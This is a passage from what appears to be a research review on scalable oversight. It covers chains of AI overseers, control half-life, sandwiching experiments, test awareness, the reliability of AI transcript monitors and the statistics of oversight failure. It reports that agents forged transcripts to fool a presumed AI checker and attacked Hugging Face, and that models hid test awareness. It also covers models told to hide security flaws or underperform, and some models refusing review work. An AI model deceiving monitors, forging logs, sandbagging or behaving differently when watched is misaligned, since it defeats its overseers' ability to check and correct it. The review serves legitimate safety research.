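Neighbours in a chain are likely to be similar, especially if the weaker model helps train the stronger one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than expected from their accuracies alone. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Nine model judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% from a Llama model, although the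 Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Developers could use different kinds of overseers, including fixed tests that involve no language model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI systems that write and test software, recommends this but adds that developers should measure how independent their checks are instead of assuming independence. For a chain of overseers, that would mean giving every model in the chain the same known failures and recording which failures they all miss.

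### Passing a test and being trustworthy

In NSO, developers trust a model once it has lost to its overseer, and have it oversee the next model. But in the games, the overseer wins by catching or containing a model that is working against it, so the developers can't use that model as the next overseer. They would have to retrain it or build another, and repeat the test until a model passed.

How far they could trust that model depends on how many of the candidates are trustworthy. Suppose an overseer rejects 90% of the untrustworthy candidates and passes all the trustworthy ones. If half of the candidates are trustworthy, 91% of those that pass are trustworthy. If only one in ten is trustworthy, 53% of those that pass are. The formula for *p*(*n*) doesn't account for this proportion. Retraining a model until it passes could make the result even less reliable, because the model might learn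 to satisfy that particular overseer, as happened in the training experiments described earlier.

An initially safe model can also change while it trains its successors. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) had models repeatedly learn from themselves. In each round, the teacher was the same model as the student but with an extra cue in its prompt, such as the word "Excellent". The student learned to match the teacher's predictions without seeing the cue, then became the next teacher. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely.

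In the version with the largest effect, Qwen3 14B's compliance rate on a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 31% to 97%, and Phi-4 14B's rose from 26% to 94%. When a simulated user who praised refusals supplied the feedback, Qwen's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. The effect was stronger in larger models, and performance on mathematics and instruction following stayed intact.

This experiment had no separate overseer, and a fixed safety test would have caught the change. But the change built up gradually, so every model might have passed a check that compared it only with its predecessor. A chain of overseers therefore needs some standard that stays the same from the first step to the last.

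Two theoretical papers are also pessimistic about building trust in stages. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) defines several grades of trust between a system and its copy, and finds that linking them can never be relied on to raise the grade. The result concerns copies, though, whereas a chain of overseers involves successively stronger models. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no finite chain of AI supervisors can guarantee safety unconditionally. The argument builds on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. Any supervisor able to audit a fully general system would itself be such a system, so adding another supervisor only moves the problem up a level. This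 rules out certainty about every possible system, but does not limit how often a chain might succeed with the particular models developers build.

### If the lines level off

The 400-point estimates also assume that ratings keep rising linearly. A plateau could raise or lower the chance of success, depending on whether the overseers or the overseen models reach it first. In the example with *G* = 500 and *D* = 300, if the overseers' ratings stop improving at the level of the first overseer, more capable models are no better at overseeing than the first. Intermediate steps then don't help, and the best chance of success falls from 18% to 15%. If the overseers instead keep improving but the overseen models' ratings level off halfway to the target, the target is only 50 points ahead of the first overseer, which can oversee it directly with a 43% chance of success.

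Engels and colleagues ignore plateaus when they search for the best number of steps, because a plateau either makes a single step best or leaves a problem they can solve on the sloping part of the line. Calculating the success rate still requires knowing where the plateaus are.

### Chains in training experiments

Nobody appears to have run a complete chain in which each model had to pass an oversight test before overseeing the next. The nearest experiments passed training labels along a chain instead. On chess puzzles, where the weakest supervisors had barely helped much larger students, Burns and colleagues trained models of intermediate size between supervisor and student. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR), most of all for the larger students, and accuracy kept improving as the gap grew instead of levelling off. They still concluded that such simple chains wouldn't be enough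 to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) studied cases where a strong model deceives a weak supervisor in areas outside the supervisor's knowledge. Placing an intermediate model between various weak supervisors and Mistral-7B consistently reduced this deception somewhat. The intermediate model may have had some of the knowledge the weak one lacked. In *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024), a weak model trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini. The intermediate step gave the final model some protection against losing accuracy, but the weak model's errors still did too much damage.

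An intermediate step helped in all three experiments, which is encouraging for NSO. But the experiments can't test whether the success probabilities of the steps multiply. Each student got a score instead of passing or failing, and the steps were not independent because each student's mistakes went into the next student's labels.

### The control half-life

Engels and colleagues suggest that a chain's estimated failure rate, in settings more realistic than their games, could be used to estimate the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. They call this probability the Compton constant, after an apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000.

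One successful chain may not be enough, because developers will keep building stronger systems. If a new chain begins after every interval τ, each has the same probability *c* of failing, and any failure is permanent, the probability of still being in control at time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = (1 − *c*)^(*t*/τ).

The control half-life is the time at which this probability reaches one half:

*t*½ = τ ln(½)/ln(1 − *c*).

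With one chain a year, a 1% risk per chain gives a half-life of about 69 years, and a 10% risk gives about 6.6 years. When *c* is small, halving the number of chains per year extends the half-life about as much as halving the risk of each. Engels and colleagues therefore point to the frequency of these chains as something policy could change.

The half-life is sensitive to uncertainty about *c*. Suppose every chain has the same risk, which is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. Averaging the two survival curves gives a half-life of about 33 chains. Using the average risk of about 5% would give 13, which is wrong because it treats the chains as independent when they share the same unknown risk.

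The argument for estimating such a probability is that regulators already set numerical risk limits for other dangerous technologies. The United States requires fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft, and less than one chance in 10,000 per year of core damage for nuclear reactors. For loss of control over AI, people mostly have guesses. Engels and colleagues cite estimates ranging from negligible to high enough to make loss of control the default outcome, including 10% to 20% from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put the probability of doom at 0.01% in a late-2025 debate, Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, but later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. A figure calculated from a chain of overseers at least has inputs that other people can measure and dispute.

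Max Tegmark, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in the same debate that AI companies should have to give independent experts quantitative evidence of safety, as drug companies do. Ball replied that aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific claims about a plane's parts, such as what its turbine blades are made of, and about how the company manages risk, rather than for proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark answered that companies can choose how to achieve safety, but governments still want to know the overall result, such as the average number of flight hours between failures.

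Neither was discussing NSO, but the exchange reveals a problem for it. Engineers can estimate how often a turbine blade fails by testing it under the conditions it will face in flight and counting failures over millions of flight hours, but nobody can estimate the rate of a permanent loss of control by letting it happen repeatedly. A chain's failure rate also differs from the rate of loss of control, because a model that fools its overseer may have no wish or opportunity to take control, and people could lose control of a system that nobody had put through a chain.

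Even so, a model with doubtful numbers can help people compare designs. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models AI systems that audit one another. Its main estimate ranged from 2.0% to 15.7% across plausible values of two inputs, and it warns against quoting such figures as detection rates for real systems. But the ranking of audit arrangements stayed the same when the assumed miss rate varied fifteenfold. NSO calculations may likewise be more useful for choosing between two ways of building a chain than for estimating how likely either is to fail.

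## Whether results carry over to systems no expert can check

In a sandwiching experiment, experts who are more capable than the model can check the result. Nobody will be able to do that for the systems that researchers are trying to prepare for. The experiments help with that preparation only if a method that works when non-experts oversee a model below expert level will also work when experts oversee a model above expert level.

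The inference from sandwiching experiments to systems no expert can check relies on the overseer knowing less than the model in both cases. But a model no expert can check is also more capable in absolute terms, which could itself affect whether oversight succeeds. In Engels and colleagues' games, the same capability gap gave different success rates depending on how capable the two models were.

### Why it might hold

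Non-experts in a well-run experiment get no help from the experts until they finish. Any success comes from the method, the model and their own abilities, and experts overseeing a stronger system would have all of these too. Those overseers might even do better, because a physicist who can't follow a model's derivation still knows which special cases to try and where such calculations tend to go wrong, while a layperson overseeing a model with the ability of a physics student does not.

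One success is weak evidence that a method will carry over, because it may have depended on some quirk of the questions. The evidence is much stronger if researchers fix the method in advance and it then works the first time in law, medicine and programming, with both small and large capability gaps. The most likely explanation would then be something general, such as lies being harder to defend than truths.

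Researchers can also test the inference at levels where experts are still available. They could develop a method with school pupils overseeing a model of undergraduate ability, predict how well it will work when undergraduates oversee a model of postgraduate ability, and then check the prediction. If such predictions held at several levels and in several fields, extending them to experts overseeing a model better than themselves would be a fairly small step. Nobody appears to have run such a series of experiments with people.

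So far, oversight methods have often failed to carry over to new tasks, even ones experts can check. The questioning techniques of 2022 did not carry over to Recchia and colleagues' harder questions, and debate was less reliable when no text was hidden from the judge. A better method might carry over more widely, but these failures show that success on one kind of task is weak evidence of success on another.

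### Errors the experts share

A sandwiching experiment scores overseers by whether they agree with experts, so it can't detect mistakes that both make. In 1980, most gastroenterologists would have rejected the answer that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. An overseer who approved that answer would have been right, but the experiment would have recorded the approval as a mistake.

A method that passes a sandwiching test may be good at leading non-experts to expert opinion rather than to the truth. The two rarely differ on well-chosen questions below expert level, but they differ more above it, and a system is most useful where experts are wrong or have no opinion. A model that learned from experts' writing may also have picked up many of their errors. Debate wouldn't expose errors that both debaters share, because neither would see anything to attack.

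### Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving, co-author of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* and now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), each began by naming beliefs he suspected the other would reject, and the other held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said he expects superalignment, the problem of aligning AI much more capable than people, to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

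Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so good sandwiching results alone could not refute it. Even if a method carried over, companies would still have to use it on every system that mattered and stop when it failed. Bad results would support his claim, though, because institutions can't use a method that nobody has.

Although Irving disagrees, he doesn't think the existing experiments settle the matter. In an online comment, he wrote that recent oversight experiments, with or without debate, have been too underpowered to detect a problem he calls obfuscated arguments, meaning that they would probably miss the problem even if it were there. He hopes for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to bring the problem out.

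Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* after running many debates with people. As in the physics debates mentioned earlier, the dishonest argument is so long that the honest debater can't find the flaw. If 100 steps are equally plausible and one is wrong, an honest debater who has to attack a single step will pick the flawed one 1% of the time. A judge who carefully checks ten steps will most likely find all ten sound.

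Most of the debates described in earlier sections had short turns and quotable answers, which left little room for such an argument. The tested models may also have been unable to build an argument whose flaw a copy of themselves couldn't find. A more capable system might manage it on harder questions, and judges who had done well in every earlier experiment would then face a kind of argument they hadn't been tested on.

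One of Irving's requirements for debate is that the first debater knows how to correctly answer the claims it has to defend. Experimenters can check this when they have an answer key. With a system no expert can check, they would have to assume it or find an indirect test.

Today's models may also lie with little effort or skill when experimenters tell them to, which would make overseers look better than they are.

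### Running out of experts

Sandwiching requires a model that is less capable than the experts, and such models are getting harder to find. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, the figure Bowman and colleagues used as their estimate for experts. Non-experts can still oversee such a model on these questions, and researchers can still score their answers against the key, but the model's ability no longer falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. The same has happened on most of the datasets in *FindTheFlaws*.

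For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert in the right area could solve a typical problem in about a day, while experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer. Each answer, usually a number, was easy to verify but hard to guess. The researchers gave the problems to five AI agents with access to the web and calculation tools.

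| Model behind the agent | Problems solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 |

The mistakes got harder to spot as the agents got better. Some mistakes by the three weaker agents would have been obvious to an expert. For example, Gemini and GLM applied formulas from a published paper to a four-dimensional problem, although the formulas hold only in five dimensions. Chandra and colleagues call Opus's mistakes subtle. In one case, Opus took its starting data from a relevant paper although the question specified different data.

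GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the organisers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. After the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems were all right. The one problem it missed, which no other agent solved either, asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its wording involved some wordplay.

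When the specialists saw answers from a system at least as good as they were, they recognised that it was right and they were wrong. This is encouraging because people can sometimes check what they failed to produce, as scalable oversight requires. But the specialists had their own answer to compare with Astra's, and the answer was a number they could recalculate. An overseer without a solution could not have made that comparison.

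The organisers also had reason to recheck an answer only where Astra and a specialist disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct. Shared mistakes are more likely when experts use AI, and some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems. An answer key made this way is less independent of the models it is later used to score.

Experts disagree with one another about research strategy, whereas physics questions have right answers for them to find. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with expert labels. Over 92 pairs, where random guessing would match the labels 50% of the time, the best model matched them 60% of the time, and the researchers estimate that humans would match them 77% of the time.

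The models still score below the humans on this task, so it should suit sandwiching, but people match the labels only 77% of the time, which makes the labels a poor ground truth. If the labels and the people were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 87% of the time, and even a perfect judge would appear to be wrong on one pair in eight. Some of the disagreement may not be error, because two good researchers can prefer different proposals when they value different things, and no level of skill would make them agree.

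The two studies show that ground truth for sandwiching experiments is becoming scarcer. Models are catching up with or passing the experts on questions with clear answers, and it is often unclear what the right answer is on the questions where models are still behind.

### Ground truth without experts

Researchers can get labels in other ways, some of which work at any level of ability. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules, whether or not any person can follow the argument. Chandra and colleagues list several open mathematical problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. In some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

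Researchers could use mathematics to test the case that sandwiching can only imitate, in which no expert knows the answer. They could give mathematicians sound and unsound informal arguments for results that no person has proved, and have them use an oversight method to judge which are sound. A proof checker would then supply the ground truth. If a method developed with students and textbook theorems also worked here, that would be direct evidence that success can carry over to problems that experts cannot check unaided.

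It would be evidence about mathematics, though. A checker can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it does or that the result is worth having. It also can't confirm that a drug is safe. Even in physics, as Chandra and colleagues point out, a calculation with a checkable answer comes only after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. In their experience, agents are much weaker at these earlier stages. The agents fixate on details that people find uninteresting, and they don't readily switch to an easier problem when the original is too hard. Chandra and colleagues haven't measured this and accept that others may have had different experiences.

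For the earlier stages, researchers can wait for the outcome. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) takes points in a long task where an AI agent could have gone in either of two directions, and labels the better one using the run's later recorded result. A model has to choose between them without seeing that result. The labels seem useful, because a smaller model trained to make these choices gave advice that raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. The paper also notes that judgments about ideas often reverse once someone implements the ideas, which is another reason to be wary of expert ratings given beforehand.

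Outcomes are harder to use for whole research programmes. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and scored them by how closely they matched what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as people, but rarely the same specific approaches. This score can't distinguish a bad idea from a good one that nobody else had, so the researchers also asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that no human paper resembled. The models' ideas probably were worse, but a reviewer who failed to see the value of an unfamiliar idea would have given the same low rating, so the study still depended on expert judgment.

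Some outcomes also come too late to be useful. An overseer might wrongly approve an unsafe plan for controlling a very capable system, and nobody will want to discover the mistake by carrying out the plan.

A third source of labels is errors that researchers plant. Someone who breaks one step of a machine-checked proof knows where the flaw is, even if they could not have written the proof. Planted errors can therefore test overseers on work far beyond their own ability. They can't show how overseers would handle errors that nobody thought to plant, which are the ones a system trying to deceive would look for.

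Testing a monitor on real errors that people have already found has a similar limitation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations and estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples staff had found by hand. AISI still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. Cases that people noticed are probably easier to notice than the rest, so a monitor's results on them may overstate how much it catches overall.

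None of these sources covers the work people would most want help with, such as a proposal for making a new kind of AI safe. Such a proposal has no formal statement to check, its outcome won't be known early, and researchers may have no correct version to plant an error in. That leaves only expert opinion, which looks rather unreliable on research proposals.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers can use all of these labels to judge whether a model's work was good during the experiment, but they also need to know whether the model would behave the same way outside it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility doesn't mean being sure of it, and may not change how a model behaves. But Apollo Research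 (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless in evaluations and act differently once in use.

There is some evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. Tests would make such a model look safer than it is. The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by always adding a fixed margin. In the OpenAI study, though, models that did better in the tests still tended to do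 better in use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

Evaluators also can't rely on a model to say when it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings as well as their written output.

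This is a particular problem for curves that relate oversight success to capability. OpenAI points out that more capable models are better at spotting a test's artificial features, so a newer generation may recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to an earlier one. Any bias from test awareness may therefore grow with the capability that researchers are plotting. In the following hypothetical example, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test.

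| Model generation | Failure rate in real use | Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 2% |

Real failures quadruple over the three generations, but the measured rate ends at half its original level. Someone who fitted a line to the last column would conclude that oversight was improving.

Experiments in which the model is instructed to deceive largely avoid this problem, since the model has no reason to hide what it was told to do. They measure how well overseers handle deception on request, but not how often or how skilfully a model would deceive for reasons of its own.

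### Agents that tried to fool a reader

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence about deception by AI agents that had not been told to deceive. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes what the agents were trying to do. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one of its investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose 2021 essay proposed sandwiching.

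The agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were supposed to prove a successful break-in. But they believed that an AI model would read their transcripts to check whether they had got the codes honestly, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents managed to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained such forgeries, all of them small.

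These agents knew that something was scoring them, but knowing this didn't make them behave well. They treated the overseer as an obstacle and shared what they learned about getting around it, which no model in the experiments described so far had the chance to do. Some risked failing their own tasks to find out how the scoring worked.

The investigators then had to do some difficult oversight themselves. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent six days at OpenAI, used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, and delegated much of the reading to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Their classifier was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with the logs, so they merged the two categories. The investigators also made mistakes, such as thinking until their third visit that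 "PHASEONE", the name of an agent, was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) collects METR's warnings about the AI models that reviewed transcripts for its investigation. One of these reviewers, GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently took an agent's own view of events at face value. OpenAI's ExploitGym runs had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model may sometimes have been reviewing transcripts by copies of itself. METR added that its analysis would not have held up if the reviewers had been deceiving the investigators. There was no answer key, so nobody knows how much the reviewers missed.

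To find out how good such readers are, Hall and Thompson tested several models on an earlier METR collection of hand-labelled transcripts. They set each model to raise a false alarm on 5% of innocent transcripts. The best ones caught nearly all the cases of agents cheating on their tasks and about 80% of those of agents hiding their abilities. METR's researchers had mostly produced the cases of hidden abilities by telling a model to underperform and then deleting the instruction from its recorded reasoning. Two newer Claude models refused to review the transcripts.

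If 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contained hidden underperformance, a reader with these rates would find 80 of them, miss 20 and wrongly flag 495 others. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable for catching every instance.

The test also depends on an inference much like the one behind sandwiching. Hall and Thompson could score the AI readers only on transcripts that people had been able to review. METR needed them for more text than its investigators could read, written partly by agents that were trying to fool a reader. The AI readers could easily perform worse in those conditions, which are becoming more common. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties that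 let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

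## What failure rate the evidence can rule out

An overseer who makes no mistakes in an experiment may still make some later, and a measured error rate of 19% may be well above or below the true rate. To work out which failure rates an experiment rules out, researchers have to allow for sample size, mistakes in the answer key, and differences between what they tested and what they want to know about. The limits below use a 95% confidence level, so about one in 20 limits calculated this way will be wrong.

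### Few answers and fewer people

When participants used the chat assistant in 2022 and their pooled vote reached maximum confidence, 16 of 84 MMLU answers (19%) were wrong. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the true error rate would run from about 12% to 29%. Of the 89 QuALITY answers at that confidence, 12% were wrong, and the interval would be about 7% to 21%.

These intervals cover how the same four people would do on more questions of the same kind. A different four might do better or worse, and statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

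design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of answers from each group of people, and ρ measures how much more alike answers from the same group are than answers from different groups. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

All 84 answers came from one group, so *m* is 84. If the true accuracies of such groups have a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, then ρ is about 0.02, the design effect is about 2.6, and the 84 answers carry as much information as about 32 independent ones. The interval then widens to between 64% and 91%. The 5.5 points are a guess, because testing one group can't show how much groups differ. Individuals certainly differed, since Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group for scoring far above the rest.

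Repeated questions have the same effect. The 953 judgments that Khan and colleagues collected covered only 47 questions, or about 20 judgments per question. With a ρ of 0.2 for judgments on the same question, they would be worth about 196 independent ones. Having more judges answer the same questions therefore adds less and less information, whereas the information grows roughly in proportion to the number of questions.

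### Failures that nobody has seen

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A developer who has run 300 trials without a failure can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 470 trials.

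Most experiments in this field are far too small to support such claims. Engels and colleagues ran 50 Wargames games for each pair of models, so an overseer that won all 50 might still lose 6% of the time. Under the assumptions described earlier, a chain that crosses a 400-point gap with 99% success needs overseers that lose about one game in 630 against equally capable opponents. Showing a loss rate that low for a single pair of models would take about 1,900 games without a loss.

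Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. An overseer can't falsely approve a right answer, so a limit on the false-approval rate has to come from wrong answers alone. If a model is right 95% of the time, researchers need about 6,000 of its answers to find 300 wrong ones.

Finding 300,000 independent questions that resemble real use and have trustworthy answers would be much harder than paying for the trials. At 20 minutes each, the time freelancers had in the confirmation-bias experiment, 300,000 trials would take 100,000 hours. At $20 an hour, the minimum rate for participants in the 2022 experiment, that comes to $2 million, which a large AI company could easily pay.

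### Mistakes in the answer key

Suppose an overseer chooses between two answers and is right with probability *a*, and the labels used to score the choice are right with probability *s*. If their mistakes are independent, the overseer and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*).

Solving for the overseer's true accuracy gives

*a* = (agreement + *s* − 1)/(2*s* − 1).

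If the overseer agrees with the labels 90% of the time and the labels are 95% accurate, the overseer's true accuracy is 0.85/0.90, or about 94%. The 90% figure is too low because some of the overseer's apparent mistakes were mistakes in the labels. But the correction depends heavily on how accurate the labels are.

| Assumed accuracy of the labels | Overseer's true error rate, given 90% agreement |
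|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0% |
| 97% | 7.4% |
| 95% | 5.6% |
| 93% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 0% |

An error of one percentage point in the estimated accuracy of the labels changes the overseer's estimated failure rate by about one point. To show that an overseer is wrong only 1% of the time, researchers would have to know the accuracy of the labels to within a fraction of a point. If that accuracy is near 95%, measuring it to within half a point requires rechecking about 7,300 labels against a better source, which doesn't exist for questions at the limit of expert knowledge.

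The assumption of independent mistakes may also be wrong. Without it, 10% disagreement with labels that are 95% accurate is compatible with any true error rate from 5% to 15%. An overseer who agreed with every label would still be wrong on the 5% of questions where the labels are wrong. Researchers can't use labels of that quality to establish an error rate much below 5% unless they know both how accurate the labels are and how the labels' mistakes relate to the overseer's.

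Label accuracy matters even more when failures are rare. If 99.9% of labels are right, a flawless overseer will seem to fail about 300 times in 300,000 trials. Experts could recheck those 300 cases, but they would have no reason to recheck a case in which the overseer and the label were both wrong, because it would look like a success.

Faults in well-known tests are common enough to matter. Bowman and colleagues, who believed they were the first to give MMLU questions to human participants, found recurring formatting errors during their pilot runs, and the benchmark's maintainers then had to fix them.

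### Errors in a fitted curve

Engels and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for each game rating by bootstrapping, repeating the fit on 200 resampled datasets to see how much the result varied. They give the success rates at a 400-point gap as single figures, such as 13.5% for Mafia.

By the Elo formula, an error of 100 points in the difference between two ratings would multiply or divide the odds of success by 10^(100/400), or 1.78. A success rate of 13.5% means odds of 0.156, so an error of that size in either direction gives a range of about 8% to 22%. This treats the 13.5% as the result of one step of oversight, whereas the published figure is for whichever number of steps from 1 to 20 worked best. If it came from two equally hard steps with the same error in each, the range would be about 6% to 26%. For Debate, a one-step estimate of 51.7% becomes a range of 38% to 66%, so the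 success rate could be clearly worse or clearly better than a coin toss.

An error of 100 points is plausible at this distance, mainly because the slope is uncertain. If the slope of the line for the overseen models is off by 0.25 in either direction, the prediction will be off by about 100 points at a gap of 400. The Arena ratings on the horizontal axis add little error, since the published intervals put every model within 8 points of its listed rating. Any interval calculated from the fit would also depend on the line staying straight beyond the tested range. More games would make the ratings more precise but would not show whether the line stays straight.

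### Adjusting caution after each failure

Some methods come with a proof that failures will stay below a limit. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes one for AI agents that lets the developer choose the limit in advance.

At each step, the agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a harmless fallback, such as doing nothing. A group of weaker overseers then scores every action. The more their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback, the larger the action's penalty. The system picks the action with the highest value of usefulness minus λ times the penalty, so a higher λ makes it more cautious. It then observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, and changes λ by

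η(ℓ − α),

where α is the target for the average loss and η sets the size of the adjustments. This feedback rule comes from conformal decision theory, a way of controlling error rates without assumptions about how the data arise.

The guarantee comes from adding up these changes. Above some level of caution, λ̄, the system always chooses the fallback, which causes no loss, so λ starts to fall again. It can therefore never rise much above λ̄. If losses kept averaging more than α, though, λ would rise without limit. After *T* steps, starting from λ₀, the average loss is at most

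α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*T*.

This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/*T*. That is 3.7 percentage points after 300 steps and 1 in 100,000 after 1.1 million steps.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each, and about half the time it had instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The quickest fix served as the fallback. The overseers were ten calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, each given the fix and four random files from the project. For comparison, the last column of the table, calculated for this report, gives the share of issues a developer could expect to solve by ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the quickest and the most thorough fix, with the odds set to let through the same share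 of flaws as the method does.

| Target for flawed fixes | Flawed fixes chosen | Issues solved | Issues solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always the quickest fix) | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| No limit (always the most thorough fix) | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, as expected from the proof. But at these targets, using the overseers' scores improved on random choice by less than one percentage point, or about one or two issues out of 300. Flaws stayed rare mainly because the system learned after every issue whether it had just let a flaw through, and became more cautious if it had. The overseers' scores helped more in a text adventure game, where the loss was the number of avoidable ethical violations. With a target of 15%,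 the agent scored about as many points as an unrestricted one, while the violation rate fell from 21.5% to 12.7%.

The guarantee therefore depends on observing the losses. Delays and random errors that cancel out do little damage, but systematic errors are worse, because if whoever reports the losses misses half of them, the true rate can settle at twice the target. Hidden sabotage is the kind of loss that people would miss, and a system that could reliably detect it after each step would have solved much of the oversight problem. The proof also requires the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the fallback. A harmful action that they score identically has no penalty, and no amount of caution rules it out.

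The method also can't learn without failing. With a target of 1 in 100,000, λ takes about 100,000 harmless steps to return to its previous value after each full loss. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

### Experts who can only say what is wrong

A cardiologist may not know what illness a patient has but may still be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such partial judgments, even on questions that no single expert can answer.

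Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is the right one. If the answer is no, they check whether the model avoided that option. A right answer always does. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (*K* − 2)/(*K* − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to have ruled out any of the wrong options. If the model avoids the rejected option on a share *q* of the questions, its estimated accuracy is

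*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

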